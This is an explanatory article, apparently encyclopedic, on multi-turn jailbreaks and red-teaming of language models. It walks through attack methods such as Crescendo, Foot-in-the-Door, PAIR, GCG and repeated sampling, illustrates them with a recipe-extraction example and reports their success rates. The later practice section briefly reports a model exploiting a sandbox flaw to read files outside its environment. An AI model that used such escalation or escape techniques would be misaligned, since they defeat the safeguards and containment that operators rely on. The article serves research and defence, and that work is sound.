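# Multi-turn jailbreaks in the red-teaming of language models

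## What red teaming, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks are

Red teaming is attacking a system, usually at its owner's request, to find its weak points before someone hostile does. In a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a weak point is a situation in which the model produces something that its developer or operator wanted it to withhold. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that causes the model to do this. Some jailbreaks fit into one message, while multi-turn jailbreaks are spread over a conversation in which each message may look ordinary on its own.

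The term "red team" comes from the military. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US armed forces in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later borrowed the word for teams that break into an organisation's network at its request and then report how they did it. People who red-team language models can type into the same chat box as everyone else, without needing a stolen password.

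### Safety training and refusal

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of examples, and it will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Safety training is developers' work to prevent this. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes two common methods. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, which reduces complex risks such as advice about weapons but does little about offensive language, because the datasets are too large to clean. They can also collect people's judgments of the model's answers and train the model to give answers that people rate highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Those judgments vary and contain errors, so this training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid them.

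The visible result of this training is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines a request. Developers teach refusal partly by example. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, describes fine-tuning, which is further training on a curated dataset that can include sample refusals. The right amount of this training is hard to find, because too much makes a model refuse harmless questions.

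Training is one layer of protection. An operator can add others by writing a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation begins, and by running filters that check or rewrite the model's inputs and outputs. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

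*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) gives two reasons from earlier research why jailbreaks work. First, a model's ability to do a task can conflict with its safety limits, and a well-made prompt exploits that conflict. Second, safety training may not carry over to every area where the model is capable. For instance, a model may read a cipher well but have been trained on few refusals in cipher. Long conversations seem to be another such area. In *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that many safeguards work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in a single message.

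### What counts as a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described them as attacks that elicit behaviour the model was trained to avoid, such as producing harmful content or leaking personal information. That definition is still useful, but its boundaries are unclear in two places.

Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters inside a language model, while prompt injection targets an application built on a model by exploiting the way the application joins its developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. Typically, an email assistant reads a message and obeys an order that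 the sender hid in it. The victim is the assistant's user, who would be the attacker in a jailbreak. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

A model that gives a dangerous reply to a plain request has failed, but nobody has bypassed its safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured this kind of failure separately from jailbreaks. They gave eight models with publicly downloadable weights 264 plain hazardous prompts, then the same prompts reworked with known single-message jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call this increase of 7.57 percentage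 points the resilience gap. A tester who reported only the higher figure would attribute to the attacks many failures that happen without them. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they refused messages that looked like jailbreaks, whatever the messages asked for.

In June 2026, two commercial models went offline in a dispute over this boundary. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Willison collected the statements that followed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had read the White House's report on the case. By her account, testers gave Fable 5 insecure code and asked for a security review, but the model refused. When they asked it to fix the code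 instead, it did, and after some manual steps they had scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic referred to "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but Moussouris considered the behavior "the model working as intended".

Her reading is more persuasive on these facts, because repairing faulty code is ordinary work for a coding model. Compliance after a refusal shows a bypass only if the second request was also prohibited. To know that, a tester needs a written statement of what the model must not do before the test begins.

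Test sets supply such statements. Each entry describes a behaviour, meaning one forbidden outcome the attacker tries to obtain. Maple and colleagues sort theirs into eleven hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property violations, and sexual content. They classify attack types separately because the same technique can be used for any of these hazards, and several techniques can be used for one hazard.

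The categories mix two sorts of risk, which *Let the Bees Find the Weak Spots* (Liu, Hou and Sui, 2025) calls "security and ethical risks". A reply poses a security risk when it gives somebody the means to do damage, such as help with breaking into a computer, although hacking has no heading of its own in the list above. It poses an ethical risk when the content itself is the problem, as with discriminatory or defamatory text. Many cases involve both, and the standard that Maple and colleagues apply scores each reply on whether it legitimises the harm and whether it enables it. The difference affects how anyone can check a result. An expert can test whether attack code runs, but readers have to judge whether a paragraph is discriminatory, and their judgments differ.

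### The sauce recipe and the formal loop

A harmless example shows how an attack proceeds. A restaurant puts a chatbot on its website. The system prompt contains the recipe for the house sauce so that the chatbot can answer questions about allergies. It also contains an instruction never to reveal the recipe. A curious customer wants the recipe.

The language model behind the chatbot is the target model. The customer is the attacker, a role that a program or a second language model can also fill. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the attack has worked. Here the judge has a copy of the recipe, reads the conversation, and scores how much of the recipe the target has revealed: 1 for nothing, 2 for an ingredient or two, 3 for about half, 4 for nearly all, and 5 for the complete recipe with quantities. A score of 4 or more counts as success. Research papers use the same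 three roles but name them differently. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for red-teaming AI agents, has a "simulator", a "target" and an "evaluation" model, while Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization devoted to multi-turn jailbreaks, call the target model the victim. They also warn against confusing the judge, which is part of the experiment and is given the attacker's goal, with a safety monitor, which is part of the deployed system and has to infer that goal.

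Whether the sauce attack is a jailbreak depends on the definition. Hong and colleagues count system messages among a model's guardrails, so by their definition it is one. Maple and colleagues exclude system prompt extraction from their benchmark. By Willison's test, the attack is closer to prompt injection, because the chatbot combines the customer's text with the restaurant's trusted instructions.

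Zhang and colleagues write those mechanics as a short formula. At turn t the attacker sends a message q_t, and the target model M produces a reply r_t:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

The vertical bar means "given". H_{t-1} is the history, that is, all the messages and replies before turn t, and the target model reads it together with the new message. Afterwards the history grows by the latest pair:

H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

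The judge J then compares the result with the forbidden behaviour x and gives a score s_t. In Li and colleagues' version, the attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ at some turn within the limit of N turns:

s_t ≥ τ for some t ≤ N

In the restaurant example, τ is 4, and N might be 10. The customer first asks about allergies, and the chatbot truthfully mentions mustard (score 2). The customer then asks about the smoky taste, and the chatbot names one more ingredient (still 2). Next, the customer asks what to buy to make something similar at home, and the chatbot reveals half the recipe (3). Finally, the customer guesses the quantities wrong and the chatbot corrects them, which brings the score to 4 at the fourth turn. If the customer had asked for the recipe outright, the chatbot would probably have refused. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in real attacks, where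 the early turns set up a context or a cooperative tone and the replies to them need not be harmful.

The result can depend on how much of the conversation the judge reads. Zhang and colleagues allow the judge to score either the latest reply alone or the whole history. If a chatbot reveals one secret ingredient per reply until the customer has them all, a judge that scores single replies would never give a score above 2, even though the chatbot has revealed the whole secret.

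A turn is one message and its reply, kept in the history, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt. A run is one complete attempt at a behaviour, from a fresh start until success or the end of the budget. A query is any call to the target model. Queries can outnumber turns because some attackers delete a failed turn from the history and try again, which is called backtracking. A strategy is the general approach that guides the wording, such as posing as a home cook. The attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which the judge finds at least one successful attack.

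### What makes an attack multi-turn

Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn if it involves at least two attacker queries and the target model's replies to them, or if the attacker coordinates several trajectories or sessions (continuous conversations) to achieve a jailbreak. This definition is precise enough for most methods, but some cases are still hard to classify.

Suppose the customer asks outright for the recipe, is refused, and sends the same request nine more times in the same chat. This literally meets the definition of a multi-turn attack, because there are ten queries, ten replies and a lengthening history. Yet Li and colleagues write in their introduction that a multi-turn jailbreak differs in kind from repeating or rephrasing one request. In their experiments, they compare an organised attack with persistent repetition, which they describe as a "multi-turn interaction".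 The two statements are consistent if one separates form from method, since repetition takes several turns but doesn't use them to develop the attack. If the customer opened a new chat for every request, the attack would lose its multi-turn form too and become ten runs of a single-turn attack.

The customer might instead paste an invented conversation into one message, in which a chatbot has already given away half the recipe. The text contains many turns, but the target model receives a single query with no earlier exchange, and it wrote none of the chatbot's replies. Li and colleagues exclude such attacks. That seems right, because the attacker has no real reply to react to, and a safeguard that inspects one message at a time can check the entire attack.

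Researchers disagree about whether methods that refine a prompt over many attempts count as multi-turn attacks. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target model's reply and writes an improved version. The attacker works through a long exchange, but the target model receives only the newest prompt each time, as if it were the first message. Liu, Hou and Sui list PAIR among multi-turn attacks. Hong and colleagues use separate headings for multi-turn techniques, refinement by attacker models and tree-structured search, though their scheme lets a method carry several labels. Li and colleagues do not include PAIR in the 45 methods they classify, even though it makes more than one query and gets more than one reply. They describe TAP, which searches over a branching tree of prompts, as the canonical tree search in their text but omit it from their table of methods.

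The formula suggests a stricter test than counting queries. An attack is multi-turn in the narrow sense if the target model gives at least one reply while its history H_{t-1} contains a real earlier exchange from the same attack. Repetition inside one chat passes this test, while the pasted dialogue and PAIR fail it. An attack that asks one question in each of several separate sessions also fails, although Li and colleagues' definition covers it. Any comparison that counts PAIR as a multi-turn attack therefore provides little evidence about what a conversation adds, because PAIR never has a conversation with the target model.

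### Four ways of organising intent

Existing surveys mostly sort attacks by technique or by how much access the attacker has. Li and colleagues focus instead on where in the interaction the attacker places the harmful intent. They searched the literature up to August 10, 2026, and coded 45 methods along four dimensions.

To do this, they split the attacker's side of the loop into two steps. For each message, the attacker first updates a strategy, σ_t, based on the history so far, then writes the message, q_t, based on the goal, the history and that strategy. The attacker may also keep several trajectories open at once and carry information between them. At the end of each turn, another step extracts the output for the judge to score. In a single conversation this is usually the latest reply, but it can also be text the attacker has pieced together from several places.

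In dialogue escalation, the content of earlier messages makes a later request seem natural, as when the customer moved from allergies to quantities. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts within one conversation also counts as dialogue escalation.

In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal and plans how to reach it. For example, a customer who fails when presenting as a home cook might return as a caterer with a large order. The attacker can also fix the whole plan in advance, so refinement in this sense does not require learning during the attack.

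Trajectory branching means holding several related conversations and using what happens in one to guide the others. The customer might keep three chats open, drop one that has stalled, and continue from the most promising. Ten turns in each of three chats would use thirty queries. Li and colleagues require this coordination, so they do not count a batch of independent attempts as branching.

Session splitting divides the goal across separate chats. The customer asks about the spices in one chat, the vinegar in another and the cooking time in a third, then puts the recipe together outside the chats. No single chat contains much that the restaurant would object to.

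These choices determine the observation scope, which is how much a safeguard has to check before the intent becomes visible. The scope can be one turn, one session or several linked sessions. The counts in the last column are totals of the labels in Li and colleagues' full list of methods.

| Way of organising intent | Observation scope usually needed | Methods with this label, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
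| Dialogue escalation | One whole session | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | One whole session | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | Related branches, linked together | 8 |
| Session splitting | Separate sessions, linked together | 3 |

The column adds up to far more than 45 because a method can use several of these, and 33 methods do. Crescendo, a well-known method that moves step by step from innocent questions towards the forbidden one, is labelled as both escalation and refinement. The search method of Liu, Hou and Sui is labelled as refinement and branching.

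Two reviewers labeled the 45 methods independently, agreed on 40, and discussed the other five. Most of the disagreements were about whether an attacker revised the strategy during the attack or only prepared it beforehand, and whether several branches amounted to one coordinated search.

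## The range of red-teaming methods

Multi-turn attacks are one part of red teaming. Developers also hire experts, pay crowdworkers by the task, train models to write attacks, and run long lists of prepared prompts. Most of these attackers treat the target model as a black box: they can send messages and read replies but can't look inside. White-box attackers also have the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A developer has the weights of its own models, and anyone can download those of open-weight models.

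### Crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early experiment in which Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. At every turn the assistant gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. Many of these choices were later used to train a model that scores harmfulness. Most conversations ran from one to four turns, and afterwards the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). On Mechanical Turk, a set of five conversations paid $7.50 to $9.50.

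Anthropic assigned the workers at random to models of three sizes, with protection that ranged from almost none to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Judging by the harmfulness scores, larger models with that training were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference for the rest. The most resistant design wrote sixteen replies and showed the worker the two least harmful, though it often resisted attacks by being evasive. Showing the model sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well had worked in the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it hardly helped against people. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than a live conversation.

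Crowdworkers have blind spots. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers repeatedly filled in the same template because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The researchers saw no attempts to make the models write malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff found that role-play could defeat the safety training, but the workers' data contained no attacks of this kind. Some workers asked for technical help that they may not have been able to assess.

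Judgments also differed on simpler material. Three reviewers rescored a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The workers' own estimate that about 35% of attacks succeeded is therefore rough.

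### Hired experts

Experts cost more. In 2024, the data company Scale AI tested what they add. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues tested four defences on 240 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set. The defences were applied to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. RR disrupts the model's internal processing when harmful content begins to form, and CYGNET is a commercial system built partly on the same idea. LAT trains the model to stay safe while something interferes with its internal processing. DERTA trains it to break off a harmful reply partway through.

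Most of the attackers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They worked through a chat window, with no view of the model's internals, and could choose among three settings for how random the replies were. The first attacker had 30 minutes to elicit a behaviour. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second attacker started over without seeing it. A reviewer checked each full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried, and that attempt was also reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then filtered out any remaining false positives.

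For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks that each use a single message. In the last column below, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from CYGNET's own paper) | 0% (from CYGNET's own paper) |

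The study's abstract reports that people had success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit rates. In the researchers' own measurements, this was true only of LAT. People stayed well below 70% against RR, and DERTA was weak against automated attacks too. The automated figures for CYGNET come from a different experiment, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result. Still, wherever the comparison was possible, people's success rate was at least 19 percentage points higher than that of automated attacks.

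It is harder to tell why the human attackers did better, because they had several turns, a choice of settings and sometimes a second or third person, while the programs had one message and a limited amount of computing. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviours, 91.62% took more than one turn, but some of those might also have worked as a single message. The researchers proposed a future experiment that would restrict people to one turn.

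A second test concerned unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Human attackers recovered the knowledge on 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. The attackers had little training in biology and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers let them work for 240 hours in total, or about eleven hours for each recovered answer.

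On the HarmBench behaviours, a successful attack took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. The researchers estimated that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. They published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. They removed the model's replies and other sensitive material, and labelled each conversation with its main tactic. One tactic is to spread the attack over a series of turns that each look harmless, as the customer did to get the sauce recipe gradually.

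The study's robustness results are out of date because it tested a small model from 2024 without the separate input and output filters that developers now add.

### Prize contests

Contests offer prizes to anyone who can break a model. Gray Swan, the company behind CYGNET, opened a contest platform called the Arena in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants in the first competition broke models from every vendor. They often broke Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

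Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says laboratories have since made their models substantially more robust. Companies have also moved from chatbots to agents, which browse the web and take actions for their users. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page. Such an attack takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

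The prize money directs contestants to the problems that sponsors want to study. Anthropic or Meta can learn a lot about hidden instructions from this contest, but it provides little evidence about what a patient user could get from a chatbot over twenty turns. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, where vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their safeguards.

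### What automated attackers share

People are inventive but slow, while programs can make thousands of attempts. Most of these programs follow the same basic design. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, calls such a program a "searcher" and divides it into three components. The state space is everything the program could try, the search goal is the result it is meant to find, and the search operation is how it gets from one attempt to the next. A program built to extract the sauce recipe might search the space of all possible customer messages for one that the judge scores at 4 or more, and have a language model rewrite the message after each failure.

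Changing any component produces a different attack. The goal can be direct, when a judge checks for the forbidden content, or a proxy, when the program looks for something easier to measure that tends to accompany success. A proxy speeds up the search but can mislead it. The searchers that Lin and colleagues list look for whole prompts or for suffixes, which are text added to the end of a prompt. In a multi-turn attack, the state is a conversation and the search space is much larger. Choosing among ten messages at each of ten turns gives ten billion possible sequences.

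In their comparison, people produce more varied attacks, while programs are more systematic and easier to scale but often repeat the same attacks. An early DeepMind experiment shows how this repetition arises.

### Test questions written by another model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for another. The target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller model then classified each reply as offensive or not. The attacker needed only the chatbot's replies, so the method works on a black box.

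Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies and penalizing it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. When they weakened this penalty, the success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word because the attacker kept exploiting one weakness.

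Only 2.3% of the untrained attacker's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries. The attacker therefore found many cases in which the chatbot answered innocent questions with insults, which hostile testers are less likely to discover. The method's main weakness was that it would miss any kind of harm the judge could not recognise. Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside human testing.

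### Searching for a message that works

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a suffix that makes the target model comply with the request before it. The result usually looks like gibberish. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave it a proxy goal, which is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. If x is the request, s the suffix and y* an agreeable opening, GCG tries to minimise

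L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s)

Here p is the probability that the model's response begins with y* given x and s, so L falls as that opening becomes more likely. A model that begins by agreeing tends to continue complying. The researchers targeted this opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers could count as success, and because one suffix might then work for many requests.

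GCG needs the model's weights to calculate which changes to the suffix would help, but suffixes found on small open-weight models also worked on some closed ones. In 2023, success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. According to Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, filters that look for improbable text now commonly block such attacks.

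PAIR uses an attacker model to rewrite a single prompt repeatedly, which keeps the prompt readable and doesn't require the target model's weights. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran 30 parallel streams of up to three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per behaviour. PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 behaviours with Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and on 48 with GPT-4, but on only four with Meta's Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. On Vicuna, a success took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

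The "twenty queries" in the title of Chao and colleagues' paper counts only successful attacks. They report 56 queries per success on Llama 2, but the 96 behaviours on which the attack failed would each have used all 90 queries. Including those queries raises the figure to about 2,200 per success. For Vicuna, the same calculation raises it from 10 to about 22.

The PAIR paper also reports that GCG used about 256,000 queries per behaviour and broke 56% of behaviours on Vicuna. That number is GCG's full query budget, not the number of queries it made before its first success. GCG's queries also go to a copy of the model that the attacker controls, where no provider can block them. PAIR clearly needs fewer queries, but the exact ratio between their query counts means little.

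### Repeated sampling

An attacker can also repeat the same request, because language models choose their words partly at random and a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth. Best-of-N jailbreaking adds small random changes to each copy, such as odd capital letters and scrambled characters. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) elicited 78% of the tested behaviours from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% from GPT-4o, with up to 10,000 samples each. Asking Claude once, without changes, worked for 0.6%. A hundred samples were enough for 41% on Claude and 50% on GPT-4o, where the test cost $9. With 500 samples, the success rate was 3.5 to 22 times as high with the random changes as with plain repetition.

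Suppose one restaurant's chatbot reveals its recipe in one try out of ten, and another's in one out of a thousand. After 100 tries the first has almost certainly given way, while the second has done so with a probability of only about 10%. In general, if p_b is the chance that a single attempt at behaviour b succeeds, then

ASR@N = average over all behaviours of [1 − (1 − p_b)^N]

Attacks elicit easy behaviours early, so the success rate after many samples depends on how many very hard behaviours there are. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of samples, and a and b are fitted constants. From the first 1,000 samples, they could predict the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A tester could therefore use a small experiment to estimate how often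 a more persistent attacker would succeed.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law and proposes a model borrowed from the physics of glass. Each behaviour has a barrier that an attempt must cross, and the barrier heights follow a bell curve. Extremely resistant behaviours are then rarer than a power law implies, so the share of unbroken behaviours falls faster and faster as N grows. Biroli fitted the model to experiments with up to 100 variations per prompt and used it to predict results at 10,000. The experiments covered small open-weight models and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. Even so, the argument fits Hughes and colleagues' own observation that their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. If Biroli is right, a tester who extends a power law from a small experiment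 will underestimate a persistent attacker.

All of this assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if the prompt never changes and the target model always gives the same reply, a thousand samples contain no more information than one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by N.

### Fixed test sets and scanners

In the simplest automated method, a tester sends a prepared list of prompts to the target model, without searching for new ones, and counts the failures. Purpura and colleagues consider this method a good fit for applications that keep no conversation history and less useful for those that do.

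Scanners package the procedure as software. garak, a free tool maintained by the chipmaker Nvidia, has "probes" that carry out known attacks, "generators" that connect it to the system under test, and "detectors" that check whether an attack worked. It then produces a report. A developer can run the same scan after every change to a model to see whether an old weakness has returned. But a clean report covers only the attacks in the tool's collection and the failures its detectors can recognise.

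| Attacker | Access | Reported cost | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Chat | $1.50–$1.90 per attack | Offensive or unethical replies | Technical harms |
| Hired experts | Chat | About 13–17 minutes per success, plus failures | Weaknesses that programs overlook | Harms outside their expertise |
| Contestants | Chat or a simulated environment | $300,000 in prizes for one contest | Unusual tricks | Problems without a sponsor |
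| Question-writing model | Queries | About 27 questions per failure found | Failures on innocent questions | Harms that its judge can't recognise |
| GCG | Weights | About 256,000 queries per behaviour | Suffixes that work on many requests | Failures on readable text |
| PAIR | Queries | Up to 90 queries per behaviour | Persuasive single prompts | Failures that need a conversation |
| Repeated sampling | Queries | 100 to 10,000 queries per behaviour | Rare lapses | New approaches |
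| Fixed test sets and scanners | Queries | As little as one query per prompt | Known weaknesses | New attacks |

### Practice in late 2026

Red-teamers still use fixed test sets on current models. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe one that Scale AI ran on six models in September 2026. People wrote its 1,849 prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%.

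In its wider red-teaming work, Scale has graders give two scores. They first rate the request without looking at the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question seem malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working security scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, since most people who ask about computer security are developers, students or defenders.

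Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring conversations as a whole and testing models as agents that write and run code, but their published percentages come from single messages. A model that fails on fewer than 1% of these messages could still fail during a conversation.

The laboratories combine several methods. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes jailbreak testing by its own staff and by outsiders, new attacks by its latest automated attackers, and regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It reports that the model is more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI puts Astra's refusal rate on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests at 91.5%, up from 59%. OpenAI chose these tests itself, so the figure is not comparable with Scale's.

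Much of the testing now targets the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards had to withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts" to bypass them, since criminals could profit from the model's abilities. The system card, a report published with the model, covers red teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards by Anthropic and outside testers.

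Outside testers also find problems unrelated to jailbreaks. In the system card for a later version, Anthropic reports that a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

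## Gradual escalation and splitting a request into parts

The simplest multi-turn attacks work mainly through the content and timing of each message. The attacker either escalates gradually or splits the request into parts.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that builds each message on the target model's latest reply. The attacker opens with a general question about the topic, picks out something useful in the answer and asks for more about it. Because the attacker can refer to an item in the previous reply, they rarely have to name the forbidden thing.

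The researchers first did this by hand. When a model refused, they edited the message and sent it again, or started a new chat if the website didn't allow editing. They allowed themselves four attempts per task and succeeded on nearly every combination of task and model.

The researchers then automated Crescendo, using GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 receives a description of the attack and some examples of successful conversations, then writes each message based on the target model's latest reply, its own earlier messages, summaries of the earlier replies and the judge's scores. If the target model refuses or a filter blocks the exchange, the program backtracks by deleting the message from the conversation, but keeps it in GPT-4's notes, marked as refused. A run ends when the attack succeeds or after ten rounds, and the program may backtrack up to ten times.

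In the restaurant example, a run might go as follows. The scores are invented, and 4 counts as success.

| Query | What the customer asks | What the chatbot does | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the sauce came to be on the menu | Tells the story and mentions smoked paprika | 2 | Continue |
| 2 | What the cook paired with the paprika | Names the vinegar and the honey | 3 | Continue |
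| 3 | The exact quantities | Refuses | – | Delete the question |
| 4 | Which of these flavours is strongest | Gives rough proportions | 3 | Continue |
| 5 | To turn its own description into a card for home cooks | Writes out nearly the whole recipe | 4 | Stop |

The customer has used five queries, but the chatbot's history contains only four turns and no refusal. The last message doesn't mention a secret recipe.

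GPT-4 also served as the judge, but it sometimes classified a reply as completing the task and then recorded a failure because the content broke its safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to check the first one's explanation and reverse such decisions.

With ten runs per behaviour, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of 50 behaviours on GPT-4 and on all 50 on Google's Gemini Pro. The average success rate of a single run was 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract reports a lead of 29–61% over other attacks on GPT-4, but these percentages are the differences in success rate divided by Crescendo's own rate. Crescendo's lead over PAIR, the next best attack on GPT-4, was 16.2 percentage points.

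These results are now of historical interest because both models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo with parts of another attack, and the combination did better than both originals on 19 of 21 target models.

### Foot-in-the-Door

In a 1966 psychology experiment, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving became much more willing to accept a large, ugly one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned it into an attack in *Foot-In-The-Door*. Before the conversation starts, an assistant model writes a series of messages, twelve in the main experiment, that escalate from a harmless question to the forbidden request.

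The program sends these messages in order and departs from the plan only when the target model refuses. It then deletes the refused message and checks whether the last accepted reply answered its question. If it did, the program treats the next step as too large, and the assistant model writes a message of intermediate harmfulness, rewording it if the target model refuses again. If the last reply was evasive, the program prompts the target model to revise it to fit the question better. The run ends with the last planned message.

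Suppose the chatbot has named the ingredients of the sauce but refuses to give quantities. The customer could ask which ingredient the cook uses most, as an intermediate step. If the chatbot had been vague about the ingredients, the customer would first ask for a fuller answer.

Weng and colleagues tested seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, and needed about 16 queries per behaviour. The average success rate was 94% on one test set and 91% on another. The success rates for GPT-4o are 88% and 84% in the paper's table, but 93% and 90% in its text. Only the table's figures fit the reported averages.

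The repairs after a refusal made a large difference on some models. Without them, success fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed ladder alone still succeeded on more than half of the behaviours in both cases.

All of these models date from before 2025. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tried an even simpler ladder on a group that included newer ones. Their attack has five fixed messages, with no repairs and no backtracking. GPT-5 filled in the details for 1,500 scenarios, and the researchers sent the last message both at the end of the conversation and on its own. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the replies. For illegal activities, the results differed greatly between models:

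| Target model | Last message alone | After the other four messages |
|---|---|---|
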